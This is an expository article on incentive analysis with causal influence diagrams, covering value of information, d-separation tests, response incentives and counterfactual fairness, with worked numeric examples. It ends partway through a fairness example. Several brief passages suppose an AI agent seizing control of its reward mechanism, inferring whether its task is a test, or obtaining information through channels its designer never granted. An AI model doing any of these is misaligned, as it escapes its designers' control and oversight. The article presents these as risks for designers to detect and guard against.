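# Incentive analysis for AI systems: which information and control channels need protection

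## Incentives and the diagrams used to find them

Incentive analysis uses a causal diagram to work out what an AI system would benefit from knowing or controlling. It applies to any system trained towards an objective, such as accuracy on a set of labels or reward in a game. Designers can use it before training because the diagram describes the set-up rather than the finished system.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reduces incentive analysis to finding which variables a system would benefit from observing before it decides, and which it would benefit from controlling. A designer can then see which information and control channels may need protection. An information channel is a path by which the value of a variable can reach the decision, and a control channel is a path by which the decision can change a variable that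 affects the objective. The DeepMind paper opens with an example of each. A classifier that sorts job applications should not use the candidate's ethnicity, and a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, should not take control of the mechanism that computes the reward.

Such behaviour comes from the objective and the environment together. No designer writes it into the objective, so reading the reward function alone would not reveal it. An agent that plays the Atari game Pong is rewarded for points, and its reward function contains nothing about the opponent's reach. But the opponent cannot return a ball it cannot get to, so the agent scores more by sending the ball out of reach, which makes it useful to know where those places are. Another example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends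 on how active the user is, which the program cannot observe; it receives only the step count from a fitness tracker. The objective does not include steps, but the step count is useful because physical activity affects both steps and fitness. If the program could observe activity directly, the step count would no longer be useful, even though the objective would be the same.

"Incentive" has a narrower meaning in this field than it does when applied to people. A system has an incentive to use a variable if an optimal policy would use it, given the system's objective and environment. An optimal policy is the best possible rule for turning what the system observes into what it does. The incentive is a property of this set-up, whether or not the system has anything like a wish. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues explain the distinction using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms. An ordinary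 causal graph can serve the physical stance, which predicts a thing from its mechanism, while a diagram with decisions and utilities can serve the intentional stance, which predicts a thing by treating it as if it pursued a goal.

Real systems fall short of optimal policies. The 2019 paper acknowledges that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but keeps it because behaviour approaches rationality as intelligence increases. Other factors also shape behaviour. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, lists computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface to the environment among them. An incentive is therefore a reason to expect a behaviour from a system that optimises well, but a poor guide to what a system will do when it has barely learned its task.

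### One decision, drawn as a diagram

The diagrams used to find incentives are causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causal arrows with some variables marked as decisions and others as utilities. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues introduce them with a one-step decision process that has four variables: the starting state of the world (S1), the system's action (A1), the resulting state (S2), and the reward (R2).

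S1 and S2 are chance nodes, which represent parts of the environment. A1 is a decision node, and the modeller doesn't give it a rule because training will supply one. R2 is a utility node, which has a numerical value, and the objective is to maximise the expected sum of all utility nodes.

S1 and A1 each have an arrow into S2, because the next state depends on the old state and on what the system does. S2 has an arrow into R2. Each arrow is a causal claim that an outside change to the variable at its tail can alter the variable at its head, but not the reverse. The arrows cannot form a loop. There is also an arrow from S1 to A1. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and this one means that the system knows S1 when it picks its action. There can be no link from S2 to A1, because S2 does not exist yet when the system acts.

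A policy fills the gap at A1. Once someone has chosen a policy π, and has put probabilities on everything else, every variable in the diagram has a definite distribution, and the policy has an expected utility:

V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes, given π]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V. For example, suppose every variable is 0 or 1, S1 is a fair coin flip, and the reward equals S2. In a "matching" world, S2 is 1 exactly when the action equals S1. In a "lopsided" world, action 1 yields S2 = 1 with probability 0.9 if S1 is 1 and 0.8 if S1 is 0, while action 0 yields it with probability 0.2 in either case. Policies that randomise can do no better than those that don't, so we only need to compare the four deterministic policies.

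| Policy | Expected reward, matching world | Expected reward, lopsided world |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always choose 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Copy S1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Choose the opposite of S1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy ignores S1 in the lopsided world but copies it in the matching world, where a system that could not see S1 would score 0.5 instead of 1.

The diagram for a task with many steps uses the same parts, with a state, a decision and a reward for each time step, and information links into each decision from everything the system has seen so far. A learning system does not start with the right probabilities, so the 2019 paper adds an unobserved node Θ to represent the unknown workings of the environment. Θ has arrows into the states whose behaviour is uncertain, but no information link into any decision. The modeller gives Θ a prior distribution, so the optimal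 policy learns about it from experience. Most of the theorems cover only diagrams with one decision, but these include diagrams of classifiers, whose output is a single decision, and of longer tasks if the choice of a whole policy is treated as one decision.

### What follows from the graph alone

Both worlds in the table have the same diagram but different parameterisations. A parameterisation specifies the values each variable can take and the probability of each value given the variables that point to it. Designers often know the structure of a system's situation long before they know any of these values or probabilities, so most incentive analysis uses only the structure.

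The standard phrase is that the one-step diagram "admits" an incentive for the system to look at S1, meaning that at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram produces the incentive. The diagram alone does not show that the system has this incentive, because in the lopsided world the system has none.

A graphical test uses only the diagram to decide whether an incentive is possible. The test for observation uses d-separation, a way of checking whether information can flow between two variables when others are already known. The test for control mostly involves following arrows. A test is sound if, whenever it rules an incentive out, no set of numbers produces that incentive. It is complete if, whenever it fails to rule an incentive out, some set of numbers does produce it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove both properties for each of their tests in diagrams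 with one decision. Completeness matters to practitioners because it means that no sound test based on the diagram alone can rule out more, so a sharper answer requires information beyond the graph.

Proofs of completeness work by constructing an example. For observation, the 2019 paper gives every variable on the relevant paths the value −1 or 1 and sets them up so that the reward is the decision multiplied by a hidden variable. A policy that sees the observation in question, along with the others, can work out the hidden variable and earn 1 every time. Any policy without that observation earns 1 and −1 equally often, for an average of 0. The proof only requires that such an example exist, so it need not resemble any situation the designer has in mind.

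A missing path is therefore much stronger evidence than a present one. The one-step diagram has no chain of arrows from A1 to S1, so no choice of numbers could let the system gain by influencing S1. It does have a chain from A1 through S2 to R2, but this shows only that influence over S2 could matter. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its tests can overestimate incentives. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that when a graph permits two variables to be statistically dependent, almost every choice of numbers makes them so. Everitt and colleagues thought this result could probably extend to incentives, which would make overestimates rare.

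This looks too optimistic for information. In the lopsided world, the starting state does affect the chance of success (0.9 against 0.8), but action 1 is better in both states and stays better if every probability changes slightly. So there are whole regions of possible probabilities with no incentive to look at S1. The underlying reason is that utility can depend on a variable even when no policy can benefit from knowing it. The 2021 paper makes this point to explain why its completeness proof cannot simply reuse the one for d-separation. A "yes" from a graphical test is therefore a reason to check the numbers, and it doesn't measure how strong the incentive is.

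### Setting a variable by hand

Several of the tests depend on the difference between seeing a value and setting it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler runs half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf by hand leaves it at 0.5. The usual notation for the second case is P(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) = 0.5, where S is the sprinkler and H the health of the grass. The "do" marks an intervention, which replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Intervening on the sprinkler does change the grass, which is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is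 switched on.

Data on how often the sprinkler is on while the grass is wet would fit an arrow from grass to sprinkler as well as the true arrow, so the direction has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. The diagrams must therefore be causal throughout, whereas earlier work on influence diagrams often required causal arrows only downstream of the decision. An appendix to the 2021 paper shows the problem with that weaker requirement, using two diagrams that agree on every probability under every policy but differ in the direction of one arrow upstream of the decision. Only the diagram with the true direction shows that an optimal decision can respond to a change in the variable at the arrow's tail.

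Other definitions depend on what would have happened in a particular case, not just on what happens on average. For these, Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model. Each variable except the decision is an exact function of the variables that point to it and one background variable, and all the randomness in the model comes from the background variables. The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy. Once the policy and the values of the background variables are fixed, they determine every other variable. The model can then define a potential response, which is the value one variable would take in that same case if someone set another variable to a chosen value.

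In Carey's version of the lawn, the background variable is the type of grass. With probability 0.9 the grass needs the sprinkler to thrive, and with probability 0.1 it thrives only without it. Write H(S=1) for the health of the grass if someone sets the sprinkler to on, and H(S=0) for its health if someone sets it to off. For the first type, H(S=1) is healthy and H(S=0) is not, and for the second type the reverse holds. Now suppose instead that 80 per cent of lawns need water, 10 per cent thrive whatever happens and 10 per cent die whatever happens. Every experiment on sprinklers would give the same results for both mixes, with a 0.9 probability of healthy grass with water and 0.1 without. But of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on, one in nine would also have been healthy without it in the second mix, while none would have been in Carey's.

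No experiment can tell the two mixes apart, because nobody can both water a lawn and leave it dry. Carey notes that some statisticians object to quantities of this kind for that reason. The objection is weaker when the modeller is also the designer and has written part of the mechanism, but it still applies to the parts of the model that describe people.

Potential responses can also be nested, which makes it possible to isolate the effect along a single causal path. In an example from the 2021 paper, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect how much the user clicks. For a user who was shown political posts, the nested response is the number of clicks if the user still saw those posts but held the opinion they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. The difference between this number and the actual number of clicks is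 the part of the effect that goes through opinion, with the direct appeal of the posts held fixed.

### From aiding decisions to predicting systems

Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory defined the value of a piece of information as the gain in expected outcome from having it before making a decision, a definition still in use. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that measured the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The analysts had too many scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a branch for every possible course of events, so they used an influence diagram, which needs only one node per variable. *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, by Howard and James Matheson, puts the invention in the mid-1970s.

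Researchers in automated reasoning paid little attention to influence diagrams. Judea Pearl, in *Influence Diagrams* (2005), attributed this to the lack of a formal basis for features such as explicit independencies and efficient inference. The field focused on Bayesian networks, which describe only chance variables. Pearl's later work on causality added interventions and counterfactuals to such graphs. In 2002, Philip Dawid combined this causal framework with decisions and utilities in what he called a functional influence diagram, the forerunner of the structural causal influence model.

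Most of this literature aimed to help a person, or a computer working for one, make a decision. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon in 1998, and Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson in 2001, gave graphical rules for spotting useless observations, mainly so that a decision-maker could drop them and find the best policy faster. DeepMind researchers and their co-authors used the same calculation as outsiders analysing somebody else's optimiser, to predict which inputs a trained system will have reason to use. This change of purpose raised new questions. A decision-maker looking for a shortcut cares about the observations already available, but someone worried about discrimination also cares about variables that the system never receives and might infer.

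Two of the four concepts in the 2021 paper, value of information and value of control, were already decades old, and the paper added graphical tests and proofs for them. The other two were new. There is a response incentive on a variable if changing the variable would change the optimal decisions, and an instrumental control incentive if the decision can affect utility through the variable. Theorists still build on the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting a trained system to report what it knows.

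The terms changed between the two DeepMind papers, which can confuse readers. The 2019 paper's "observation incentive" became value of information in 2021, and its "intervention incentive" became value of control. "Incentive" was too strong a word in the second case, because it suggests that the system will act, which "value" does not. On the 2019 definition, a system can have an intervention incentive on something it cannot influence, and the paper gives the strength of gravity as an example. "Control incentive" was an earlier name for the instrumental control incentive and is still sometimes used. *MONA* (2025), which applies the 2021 test to compare two ways of training an agent, uses the term in this sense in its main theorem.

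## Information a system would use if it could

Howard's value of information, the gain from seeing one more variable before deciding, can be written for a variable X and a decision D as

VoI(X) = V\*(with a link X → D) − V\*(without the link)

where V\* is the expected utility of an optimal policy. Adding or removing the link leaves every other number in the model alone, because the modeller assigns no probabilities to the decision. In the matching world of the previous section, seeing the starting state is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and in the lopsided world it is worth 0.85 − 0.85 = 0. The value is never negative, since a policy is free to ignore what it sees.

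A variable that the system already observes is material if removing the link from it to the system's decision would lower the best achievable expected utility. A variable that the system doesn't observe has value of information if adding such a link would make it material.

Decision analysts also call this the "value of clairvoyance". *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) cautions that the difference only approximates the strict value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. Incentive research uses the difference itself, because the question there is whether it is above zero.

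The definition applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. The calorie program from the previous section would score perfectly if it could see the user's resulting fitness before choosing its advice, but the fitness depends on the advice. A link from fitness back to advice would create a loop, which the diagrams do not allow. In a task with several steps, the system can observe the result of an early action before choosing a later one, so the result's value of information is well defined for the later decision.

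### How information travels through a graph

The graphical test uses d-separation, which involves checking every path between two variables, given what is already known. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Three patterns of arrows and nodes determine whether information gets through.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way. Suppose the fitness tracker also estimates walking distance from the step count alone, so that activity → steps → distance estimate. The estimate gives information about activity, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the step count, because knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks it.

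In a fork, one variable affects two others, as activity affects both the step count and fitness. A high step count is evidence of good fitness only because activity affects both. Once activity is known (and the calorie advice is fixed), the step count gives no further information about fitness, so knowing the middle variable blocks a fork too.

A collider, by contrast, blocks a path until the middle variable or something downstream of it is known. Everitt and colleagues borrow Pearl's example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, but if the alarm is known to have rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Knowing about a call from the security company, which is downstream of the alarm, also opens the path.

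A path is blocked if any point on it blocks it. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated variables are statistically independent given the known variables, whatever probabilities the modeller later assigns.

### The test and how to run it

In a diagram with one decision, a variable X that the decision does not affect can have value of information if and only if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. In symbols, the condition is

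X ⊥̸ U_D | {D} ∪ Pa_D \ {X}

where U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, Pa_D is the set of observations, and ⊥̸ stands for d-connection. Utility nodes that the decision cannot affect don't count, because knowing more about them would not help anyone choose. Treating the other observations as known removes information that the system already has.

For small diagrams, the 2019 paper gives a procedure that needs only a pencil:

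1. Mark the decision and every observation, except the variable under test.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node. If there is no such route, no variable has value of information.
3. From the utility node, go backwards against the arrows without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node you may turn round and go forwards.
4. When going forwards, you cannot pass through a marked node either, but on reaching one you may turn round and go backwards from it, as in step 3.

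The diagram admits value of information for a variable if some route reaches it. A route can turn at an unobserved node if both arrows point away from the node (a fork), or at an observed node if both arrows point into it (a collider).

The paper's example has a decision D, a utility node U, observations Y2 and Z2, and hidden variables X and Y1. Arrows run into U from D, Z2 and X, and into Y2 from X and Y1. A route from D goes forward to U, then back to either Z2 or X. It ends at Z2 because Z2 is marked. X is unmarked, so the route can continue forward from X to Y2, and because Y2 is marked, it can then go back to Y1. The diagram therefore admits value of information for X, Y1, Y2 and Z2.

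Y1 can be useful to the system even though it has no effect on utility. Suppose X is a temperature the system cares about, Y2 is a thermometer reading it has, and Y1 is the thermometer's error. Knowing the error would help the system infer the temperature from the reading. The procedure would never reach a variable whose only arrow led into Z2, because Z2 affects utility directly and the system already knows its value.

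### The fitness tracker in numbers

Suppose the user's activity is high or low with probability 1/2 each, and the step count shows the right level 80 per cent of the time. The distance estimate copies the step count 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. Utility is 1 if the calorie advice fits the user's activity and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the program observes | Best expected utility |
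|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Distance estimate only | 0.74 |
| Step count only | 0.8 |
| Step count and distance estimate | 0.8 |
| Physical activity | 1.0 |

If the system has only the estimate, its best policy is to trust it. The advice is then right if the step count and the copy are both correct (probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or if both are wrong, so the errors cancel (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). If the system has both readings, its best policy is to follow the step count, which is right 80 per cent of the time even when the estimate disagrees, because the copying error is unrelated to activity.

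A variable's value of information depends on what else the system can see. The distance estimate is worth 0.24 to a program with no other data and nothing to a program that has the step count. The step count is worth 0.3 on its own, but only 0.06 to a program that already has the estimate. Activity is worth 0.2 to a program that has the step count, and once a program can see activity, the estimate and the step count are worth nothing to it.

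We can find the same zeros from the graph alone, without the numbers. The only path from the distance estimate to fitness runs through the step count, and observing the step count blocks it. The path from the step count to fitness runs through activity, and this path stays open as long as the program cannot observe activity.

### Requisite observations

An observation that passes the test is requisite, meaning that the graph alone does not show it to be useless. With both readings available, the step count is requisite and the distance estimate is not. Removing the links from all non-requisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, which here keeps the link from the step count to the advice and drops the link from the distance estimate. Two later tests, for response incentives and value of control, start from this smaller diagram so that a useless input is not mistaken for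 a route by which a variable could matter.

Removing these links does not lower the utility the system can achieve. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues start with any optimal policy for the full diagram, pick one possible value for the non-requisite observations, and have the policy act as if those observations always had that value. Given the requisite observations, the true value carries no information about the utility that the decision can affect, so the altered policy does equally well.

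This shows only that some optimal policy ignores the non-requisite observations. Another optimal policy might use them to break ties. If two kinds of advice were equally good for a user, a program could use the distance estimate to choose between them and still be optimal. A trained system may therefore react to an input that doesn't help it achieve its objective.

Removing observations one at a time can also mislead. If two trackers both report activity perfectly, removing either one leaves the best expected utility at 1, so neither observation is material, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. A designer who checked each input separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The graphical test classes both as requisite because it does not rely on the trackers being perfect.

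### Why dependence is not enough

If the test rules a variable out, it follows almost directly from d-separation that the variable is not worth knowing. Completeness, the other direction, is harder to prove because utility can depend on a variable that is not worth knowing. In the lopsided world, for example, utility depends on the starting state, but knowing that state has no value.

The same thing can happen after a small change to the fitness tracker. In this version, the distance estimate comes from a satellite receiver instead of the step count, matches the user's activity 74 per cent of the time, and has errors unrelated to the tracker's. The estimate is d-connected to fitness even when the program has the step count, because there is an open path through activity. It is also informative. If the step count shows high activity, the probability that activity is high is about 0.92 when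 the estimate agrees and 0.58 when it disagrees. Both probabilities are above one half, so the best advice follows the step count either way. The estimate helps the program predict how likely its advice is to succeed, but the best expected utility stays at 0.8.

The result depends on the numbers. If the receiver were right 90 per cent of the time, the best policy would follow it instead, and the receiver would be worth 0.1. The receiver could also gain value if the program had a new option. Suppose the program could give moderate advice worth 0.6 whatever the user's activity. With the original 74 per cent receiver, it would do best to give moderate advice whenever the two readings disagreed, which would raise its expected utility from 0.8 to about 0.806.

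The standard completeness result for d-separation guarantees only that some set of numbers makes two d-connected variables dependent, and those numbers could be like the 74 per cent receiver's. In 1999 Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a proof for value of information that treated dependence as sufficient. The 2021 paper identifies this gap and describes its proof as the first correct one. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim found the result independently in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim, both after a preprint of the DeepMind work had appeared.

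The 2019 proof closes the gap using the construction described earlier, in which the reward is the decision multiplied by a hidden variable. In a simple case, S0 and S1 are random signs and S1 is the hidden variable. X copies S0, and the observation O equals S0 × S1. A system that sees both X and O can calculate S1 as X × O, but without X it knows only whether the two signs agree. Longer paths with more colliders work the same way, with each observed collider showing whether the sign changes at that point.

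In this task X is useless by itself, like a decryption key without the encrypted message, because S0 and S1 are unrelated. An audit that measured how well each input alone predicted the target would classify both X and O as harmless, although together they determine the answer. The graphical test detects the combination because it treats the other observations as known.

### When the system cannot see the variable

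When a system observes a variable, value of information means that an optimal decision may depend on that variable. When the variable is hidden, it can mean one of two things in practice, according to Everitt and colleagues. One is that the system partly infers the variable from what it does observe, as the calorie program infers activity from steps. A system could similarly infer a job applicant's ethnicity, or whether its current task is a test.

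The other possibility is that the system finds access that the designer left out of the diagram. The 2019 paper compares this to a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards, or a company that orders an extra market analysis before making a decision. In both cases the decision-maker obtains valuable information that has no link to the decision in the original diagram. A calorie program that could read the phone's location history would be similar if the designer had modelled only the tracker.

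Neither of these follows from value of information alone. Without a tracker, knowing activity is worth 0.5 to the program, but the program has nothing to infer activity from. The size of the value still helps show how much is at stake. If the program already has the step count, perfect knowledge of activity is worth 0.2, so a noisy measurement of activity cannot be worth more than that. If obtaining the measurement reduced the program's utility by more than 0.2, an optimal policy would not obtain it. A designer can treat value of information on a hidden variable as a reason to look for proxies and unplanned routes to it, and then judge separately whether the system could use them.

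### Several decisions

A system that acts repeatedly is harder to analyse, because one decision can make another unnecessary. Suppose the system can observe X when it makes an early decision and again when it makes a later one, and the reward is 1 if the later decision matches X. The system could copy X in the early decision and pass it on, but it can copy X directly in the later one, so observing X early doesn't increase the reward it can get.

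van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete graphical test for diagrams with more than one decision. The test covers soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that, at each one, the system can choose the best rule without knowing which rules it followed at the decisions before. A system that remembers all its past observations and actions always satisfies this, and so do some systems that forget.

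The test removes non-requisite links one at a time until none are left, because removing one can make another non-requisite. For example, suppose X is an input to both decisions, and the early decision has no effect except as an input to the later one. The later decision doesn't need that input because it already has X, so the test removes the link between the decisions. The early decision then cannot affect utility, so its own link from X becomes non-requisite. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the order of removal makes no difference and that a link removed in this way never has value. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved that every remaining link from a chance node has value for some set of numbers.

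The proof requires tasks in which later decisions cannot make up for earlier ones. In the two-decision case, there is a hidden string of two random bits, and X is 0 or 1. At the early decision, the system chooses which bit it will see at the later one. At the later decision, it sees that bit and X, then names a position and states the bit there. It earns one point if the bit is correct and another if the position equals X. If the system can see X at the early decision, it chooses the bit at position X and scores 2 every time. If it cannot, it chooses the wrong bit half the time. In those cases its best option is to name position X and guess the bit, for an expected 1.5 points, so the overall average falls to 1.75. Seeing X at the early decision therefore raises the expected score by 0.25, even though the system sees X at the later decision either way.

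The paper applies the test to a system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. The suggestions can have value of information because the system can learn about the reward from them. This is still true if the human's actions also affect the world directly.

The proof does not cover a system's memory of its past decisions. Suppose an early decision affects both a later decision and the utility, and the later decision also affects the utility. The test keeps the link between the two decisions, but that link is worthless whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram, because the system can fix the early decision in advance and doesn't need to look it up when making the later one.

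Past decisions can be worth remembering in insoluble diagrams. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simple case. The system sees a coin flip before its first decision, but sees only that first decision when it makes its second. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The system can score 1 by using its first decision as a note to itself, but averages 0.5 without the note. The diagram is insoluble because the right way to read the note depends on how the system wrote it. For example, if the system recorded the opposite of the coin, it has to reverse the note when it makes the second decision. An agent that drops old observations from its memory can end up in this situation.

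Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 test for insoluble diagrams can show that some observations and past decisions are useless, but nobody has proved it complete. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its several conditions is necessary, assuming that every decision can affect the outcome and that every observation is d-connected to the outcome given the decision and the other observations. Under these assumptions, if the condition fails for every observation in the diagram, each observation has value for some set of numbers. The theorem does not cover diagrams in which the condition fails for only some observations.

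An earlier decision can pass on so much information that the target decision no longer needs the observation under test. In one example, the earlier decision sees enough to work out a hidden bit and can send it straight to the target decision. The proof avoids this problem by making the hidden string longer than the message. The earlier decision can send only one bit, and the target decision needs the observation to know which position the bit came from. So in an insoluble diagram, whether an observation has value can depend on how much information a system can pass to itself, which the arrows do not show.

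Whether the full test is complete still appears to be an open question. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) also studies decision-makers with imperfect memory, but it uses explicit decision trees instead of influence diagrams. It defines the value of information as a ratio. For example, perfect information has a value of 2 for a buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon.

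## Keeping protected attributes out of a classifier

The simplest way to stop a classifier from using a protected attribute, such as ethnicity or gender, is to delete it from the inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses this remedy as "fairness through unawareness", which counts an algorithm as fair as long as it does not explicitly use the attribute. But other inputs can be proxies, meaning that they carry the same information, as the step count did for physical activity in the previous section.

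In one example, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will charge this group more without recording anyone's race. The insurer uses colour because it is a sign of aggression, and the higher price for this group is a by-product.

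Kusner and colleagues also tried deletion on real data, a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex, and then dropped race and sex. The root mean squared error rose from 0.873 to 0.894. To see whether the reduced model was still sensitive to race, they fitted a causal model to the data, generated students from it, changed the students' race and compared the predictions. The predictions still shifted, although less than those of the full model. This check depends on the accuracy of the causal model, in which race, sex and one hidden variable ("knowledge") affect all three scores.

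### Response incentives

Value of information does not detect this problem, because a classifier with a good enough proxy gains nothing by seeing race as well, even though its decisions depend on race through the proxy. The response incentive, from the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, covers such cases. A policy responds to a variable X if, in at least one possible case, setting X to a different value by hand would change the decision. With D for the decision and D(X=x) for its potential response, the condition is

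D(X=x) ≠ D, for some value x and some setting of the background variables.

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A system can respond to X without observing it, by observing and using something that X affects.

The graphical test first removes the links from useless observations, which gives the minimal reduction. A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if the arrows in the minimal reduction lead from X to the decision. In the calorie example, activity affects the step count and the step count informs the advice, so the diagram admits a response incentive on activity. It admits none on the distance estimate, because the minimal reduction has no link from the estimate to the advice.

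This test counts only paths that follow the arrows, because changing a variable by hand alters only what lies downstream of it. The test for value of information also allows paths that run against the arrows. If the minimal reduction has no forward path from X to the decision, some optimal policy relies only on observations that X cannot affect, so it makes the same decision whatever X is. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose numbers for the model so that the path carries information every optimal policy has to act on.

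Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example on a stop button. On a protected attribute it is usually a warning.

### Counterfactual fairness

A predictor is counterfactually fair, by the definition of Kusner and colleagues, if each person would have the same chance of each decision had their protected attribute been different. For an attribute A, a person with A = a and any other value a′, the condition is

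P(D(A=a′) = d | inputs, A=a) = P(D = d | inputs, A=a), for every decision d.

Calculating the left-hand side takes three steps. The modeller estimates the background variables from what is known about the person, sets the attribute to a′, and then recalculates everything downstream of the attribute, including the person's other inputs, before running the predictor. If race affects which school a person attends, for example, the predictor uses the school they would have attended if their race had been a′.

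A weaker rule would require only that the average decision stay the same when someone intervenes on the attribute. Kusner and colleagues reject it because a system could discriminate strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half, and the two effects would cancel out.

Everitt and colleagues proved that in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. The connection is easiest to see for a policy that doesn't randomise. Its inputs determine its decision, so if changing the attribute would alter the decision in even one case that can occur, the probabilities in the definition of counterfactual fairness will differ. When there is a response incentive, more data and a better optimiser will not make an optimal policy fair.

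Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but training may still find an unfair one. Kusner and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that any predictor is counterfactually fair if none of its inputs is downstream of the protected attribute. They acknowledge that in many real problems few inputs, if any, pass this test. None did in the law school data, since they thought race and sex biased all the scores. They instead estimated each student's hidden knowledge and predicted from that, which raised the error to 0.929. A version with stronger assumptions about the scores had an error of 0.918.

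### Predicting grades

The 2021 paper applies the theorem to a university that predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. The hypothetical example assumes that race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade, while gender affects none of these. The minimal reduction therefore drops the link from gender to the prediction and keeps the link from high school, so a forward path to the prediction remains from race but not from gender. A predictor could be unfair with respect to either attribute, since both are upstream of the prediction in the original graph, but only unfairness with respect to race can improve its accuracy.

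The paper gives no numbers, so this example assumes two equally large groups, two schools and two possible grades. The school matches the group 70 per cent of the time, and the grade follows the school 90 per cent of the time. A predictor given only the group is right when the school matches the group and the grade follows the school (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), or when neither holds (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

| What the predictor observes | Best accuracy | Value of information for group | Response incentive on group |
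|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| School and group | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Group | 0.66 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.16 | No |

When the school is an input to the predictor, adding the group doesn't improve accuracy, but the group still affects predictions through the school. The top two rows show that removing the group from the inputs changes neither the accuracy nor the response incentive.

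The size of the effect on individuals depends on facts that can't be inferred from the data. Perhaps 40 per cent of students go to whichever school is typical of their group, and the rest, split evenly between the schools, would go to the same one regardless. Changing the group would then change 40 per cent of the predictions. Or perhaps 70 per cent always go to the school typical of their group and 30 per cent always go to the other one. Changing the group would then change every prediction. In both cases, 70 per cent of students attend the school typical of their group, and there is a response incentive.

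Everitt and colleagues recommend removing the predictor's access to the school. This ends the response incentive, but here it also lowers accuracy by 0.4, to the level of guessing. Value of information for the group rises from 0 to 0.16, so any input that reveals the group would now improve the predictions. Suppose the designer overlooks a postcode that depends on the group, matches it 90 per cent of the time and has no other connection to the school. An optimal predictor would base its predictions on the postcode and be right about 63 per cent of the time, and the response incentive would return. A designer who removes a proxy should therefore test for value of information afterwards.

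### The Berkeley admissions case

Counterfactual fairness treats all routes from the attribute to the decision alike, which can be too strict. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, men were admitted at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Judea Pearl argued that the university was not discriminating, since gender affected admission only through department choice. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this argument assumes the university used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department. They compared such a university with one that covertly wants fewer women and lowers the admission rate in departments women tend to apply to.

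Both universities base the decision on the same input, and gender affects it by the same path, so the diagrams admit a response incentive on gender in both cases. Once the department choice is known, gender can still have value of information for a university that is trying to change the balance of men and women, but not for one that only wants to fill its departments. This suggests that the university trying to change the balance is using department choice to infer gender.

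An outsider may not know a university's objective. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage for machine learning here, because the people who train a system know what it optimises. This advantage holds only if they also know what is in the labels. A classifier trained to reproduce the second university's past decisions would have the innocuous objective of accuracy, but it would still learn to mark down applicants to the departments that women prefer.

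Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, work through a similar case. Reviewers scoring résumés give 5 points for a degree in either maths or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 per cent of the mathematicians and 20 per cent of the statisticians. A model given only the degree, and trained to minimise squared error, predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians.

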